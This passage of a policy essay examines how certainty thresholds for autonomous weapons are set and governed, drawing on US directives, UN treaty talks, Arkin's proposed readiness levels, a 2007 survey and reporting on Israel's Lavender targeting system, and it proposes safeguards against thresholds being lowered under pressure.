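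The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and it requires more testing if a system is changed after operational testing. It doesn't specify whether changing τ counts. If it does, a commander can't adjust τ during a campaign without waiting for more tests, but otherwise she can operate the weapon under untested conditions. Testers should probably try several values beforehand and let her choose among those.

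The directive may change because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI in warfighting and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. This affects thresholds because a weapon outside the definition can avoid the senior review, whatever its τ.

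The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 also doesn't specify the standard. NDTV quotes it as saying that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

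International talks have produced even less detail. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles, which cover human responsibility, legal reviews and risk assessment but include no figure for certainty or error. Anews reports that a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

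The conference ended on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so one member's objection can stop a new measure. Even if someone proposed a minimum value for τ, the members seem very unlikely to adopt it.

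The International Committee of the Red Cross urges states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. The ban on targeting people would remove the threshold for "combatant" altogether, since no score would permit an attack. The governor would still need a threshold for "tank" or "military truck", and attacking a truck could still kill the people inside. The ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on testing. A weapon with uncalibrated scores is unpredictable at any value of τ, because nobody can say how many of its attacks will be mistakes.

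### A lawyer's baseline

Arkin has returned to the question of standards in a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and two colleagues, proposes "autonomous readiness levels", scores that would show testers, commanders and operators how well a weapon complies with the law and with broader ethical values in a particular use. Two of the four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

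A weapon would get a level for each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. In the example for responsibility, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means minimal legal compliance "as defined by a JAG lawyer", a lawyer in the US military's legal corps. Higher numbers are percentage improvements over that baseline. A letter can mark effort beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately reducing harm to civilians as far as possible.

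To work out the levels, evaluators start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and break it down into claims small enough to check against observations. They rate how ethically difficult the mission is and how capable the weapon is on paper. A simulator then generates many variants of the mission, and the evaluators score what the weapon does in each.

This would improve on the Army project in two ways. The level applies to a weapon in a particular use, so a drone could get a good level for the desert and a bad one for a town. The many variants would also make it possible to count mistakes, which the two demonstrations in 2009 didn't allow. The simulator would record target sensing, among other things.

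The lawyer's baseline brings back the old difficulty, however, because she has to turn "reasonable" into something a tester can measure, and the levels depend heavily on the figure she chooses. Suppose 4% of a weapon's simulated attacks are wrongful. If she decides that the law allows up to 5%, the weapon is a 20% improvement on the legal minimum, but if she decides on 10%, it is a 60% improvement. Two lawyers who disagree about the law could therefore give the same weapon very different levels. A commander who saw only the levels wouldn't know why they differed, so she should see the error rate as well.

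A manufacturer could also improve its level by raising τ for the test. That would be harmless if the weapon kept that τ in service, but a commander who later lowered it would be relying on a level that no longer applied. The level should therefore include the value of τ used in the test.

Arkin and colleagues report no results and present the network of claims as still under development. Their worked example comes from the earlier project: the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. As in that project, the drone has already identified the convoy when the example begins.

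### What the public wanted in 2007

A lawyer's baseline is a minimum, and many people want robots to meet a higher standard. In a 2007 Georgia Tech online survey, 66% of participants favoured higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The survey compared roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Arkin reports that the participants came from many countries, but only 11% were women. The 66% figure doesn't represent the public of any country, let alone people who live where such weapons would fly.

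Military participants and policymakers were more likely than the public and roboticists to favour the same standards for robots and soldiers. So the groups most likely to set τ were less inclined to want it higher. Americans favoured less stringent standards for robots than participants from elsewhere did. These comparisons are tentative, because the researchers analysed only the roboticists' answers quantitatively and compared the four groups qualitatively.

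In the same survey, 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which is hard to reconcile with letting two officers force it to fire. And 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations, so presumably no value of τ would have been high enough for them.

The survey's questions were about ethical standards, not certainty, so even a perfect sample wouldn't have produced a threshold. Somebody who wants robots to meet a higher standard may want a certainty threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.95, or may want the robot to take prisoners where a soldier would shoot. The answers are also nearly twenty years old, and few people at the time had seen a machine recognise anything.

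### Lavender

In its war in Gaza, Israel has used a system called Lavender to list people as possible targets. Lavender isn't an ethical governor, since it doesn't check attacks against rules or block them, and people order the strikes. But it reportedly gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score makes someone a possible target. That cutoff is said to have moved with the demand for targets.

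The journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli army's Lavender system in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army began to rely on this list after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90% accurate. After that, an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

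The number of people on the list depended on the threshold the army set, which varied. One officer said that on days with too few targets with a sufficient score, they attacked at a lower threshold, while their superiors pressed them for more targets. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

The army denied much of this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. The army and the officers are partly describing the same thing under different names, since a database that ranks people can work as a prediction if officers treat the ranking as one. But the officers were anonymous, and outsiders haven't been able to inspect the software or its settings.

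Later reporting supports parts of this account but doesn't settle it. Human Rights Watch, which had no access to the system, concluded in September 2024 from public statements, press reports and interviews that Lavender assigns such scores and that officers set the threshold above which a person becomes a target. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said its forces had followed the law. The limit of 20 concerns harm to bystanders rather than certainty about the target, but it is another number that officials loosened under pressure.

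In August 2025, *+972 Magazine*, *Local Call* and *The Guardian* reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they don't measure Lavender's error rate, because many of the other people killed may have died beside someone the army had identified correctly, and some fighters may be missing from the list.

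A hypothetical example shows why a cutoff that follows demand is dangerous. Suppose a calibrated system scores 1,000 people at 0.95, another 2,000 at 0.80, and another 4,000 at 0.50.

| Number of targets wanted | Lowest score accepted | Expected number of people wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 450 |
| 7,000 | 0.50 | 2,450 |

Tripling the number of targets multiplies the mistakes by nine. The earlier accuracy check would not reveal this, because a sample from the first 1,000 contains nobody with a score of 0.80. If officers found Lavender 90% accurate at one cutoff and then lowered the cutoff, the 90% figure did not apply to the names they added.

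An armed force could guard against this by letting any authorised person raise the governor's τ but requiring a second key to lower it. The second key should belong to someone who isn't responsible for finding targets, perhaps a legal adviser with access to the test results. Ordinary two-key permission wouldn't be enough, because an operator and her superior would have been under the same pressure in the situation the Israeli officers described.

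The second key would protect only the threshold, τ. If the same pressure led engineers to count civil defence workers as combatants in the training data, more people would reach a score of 0.95 without any change to τ. The training data's definition of a combatant and the software that calculates the score need the same protection as τ.
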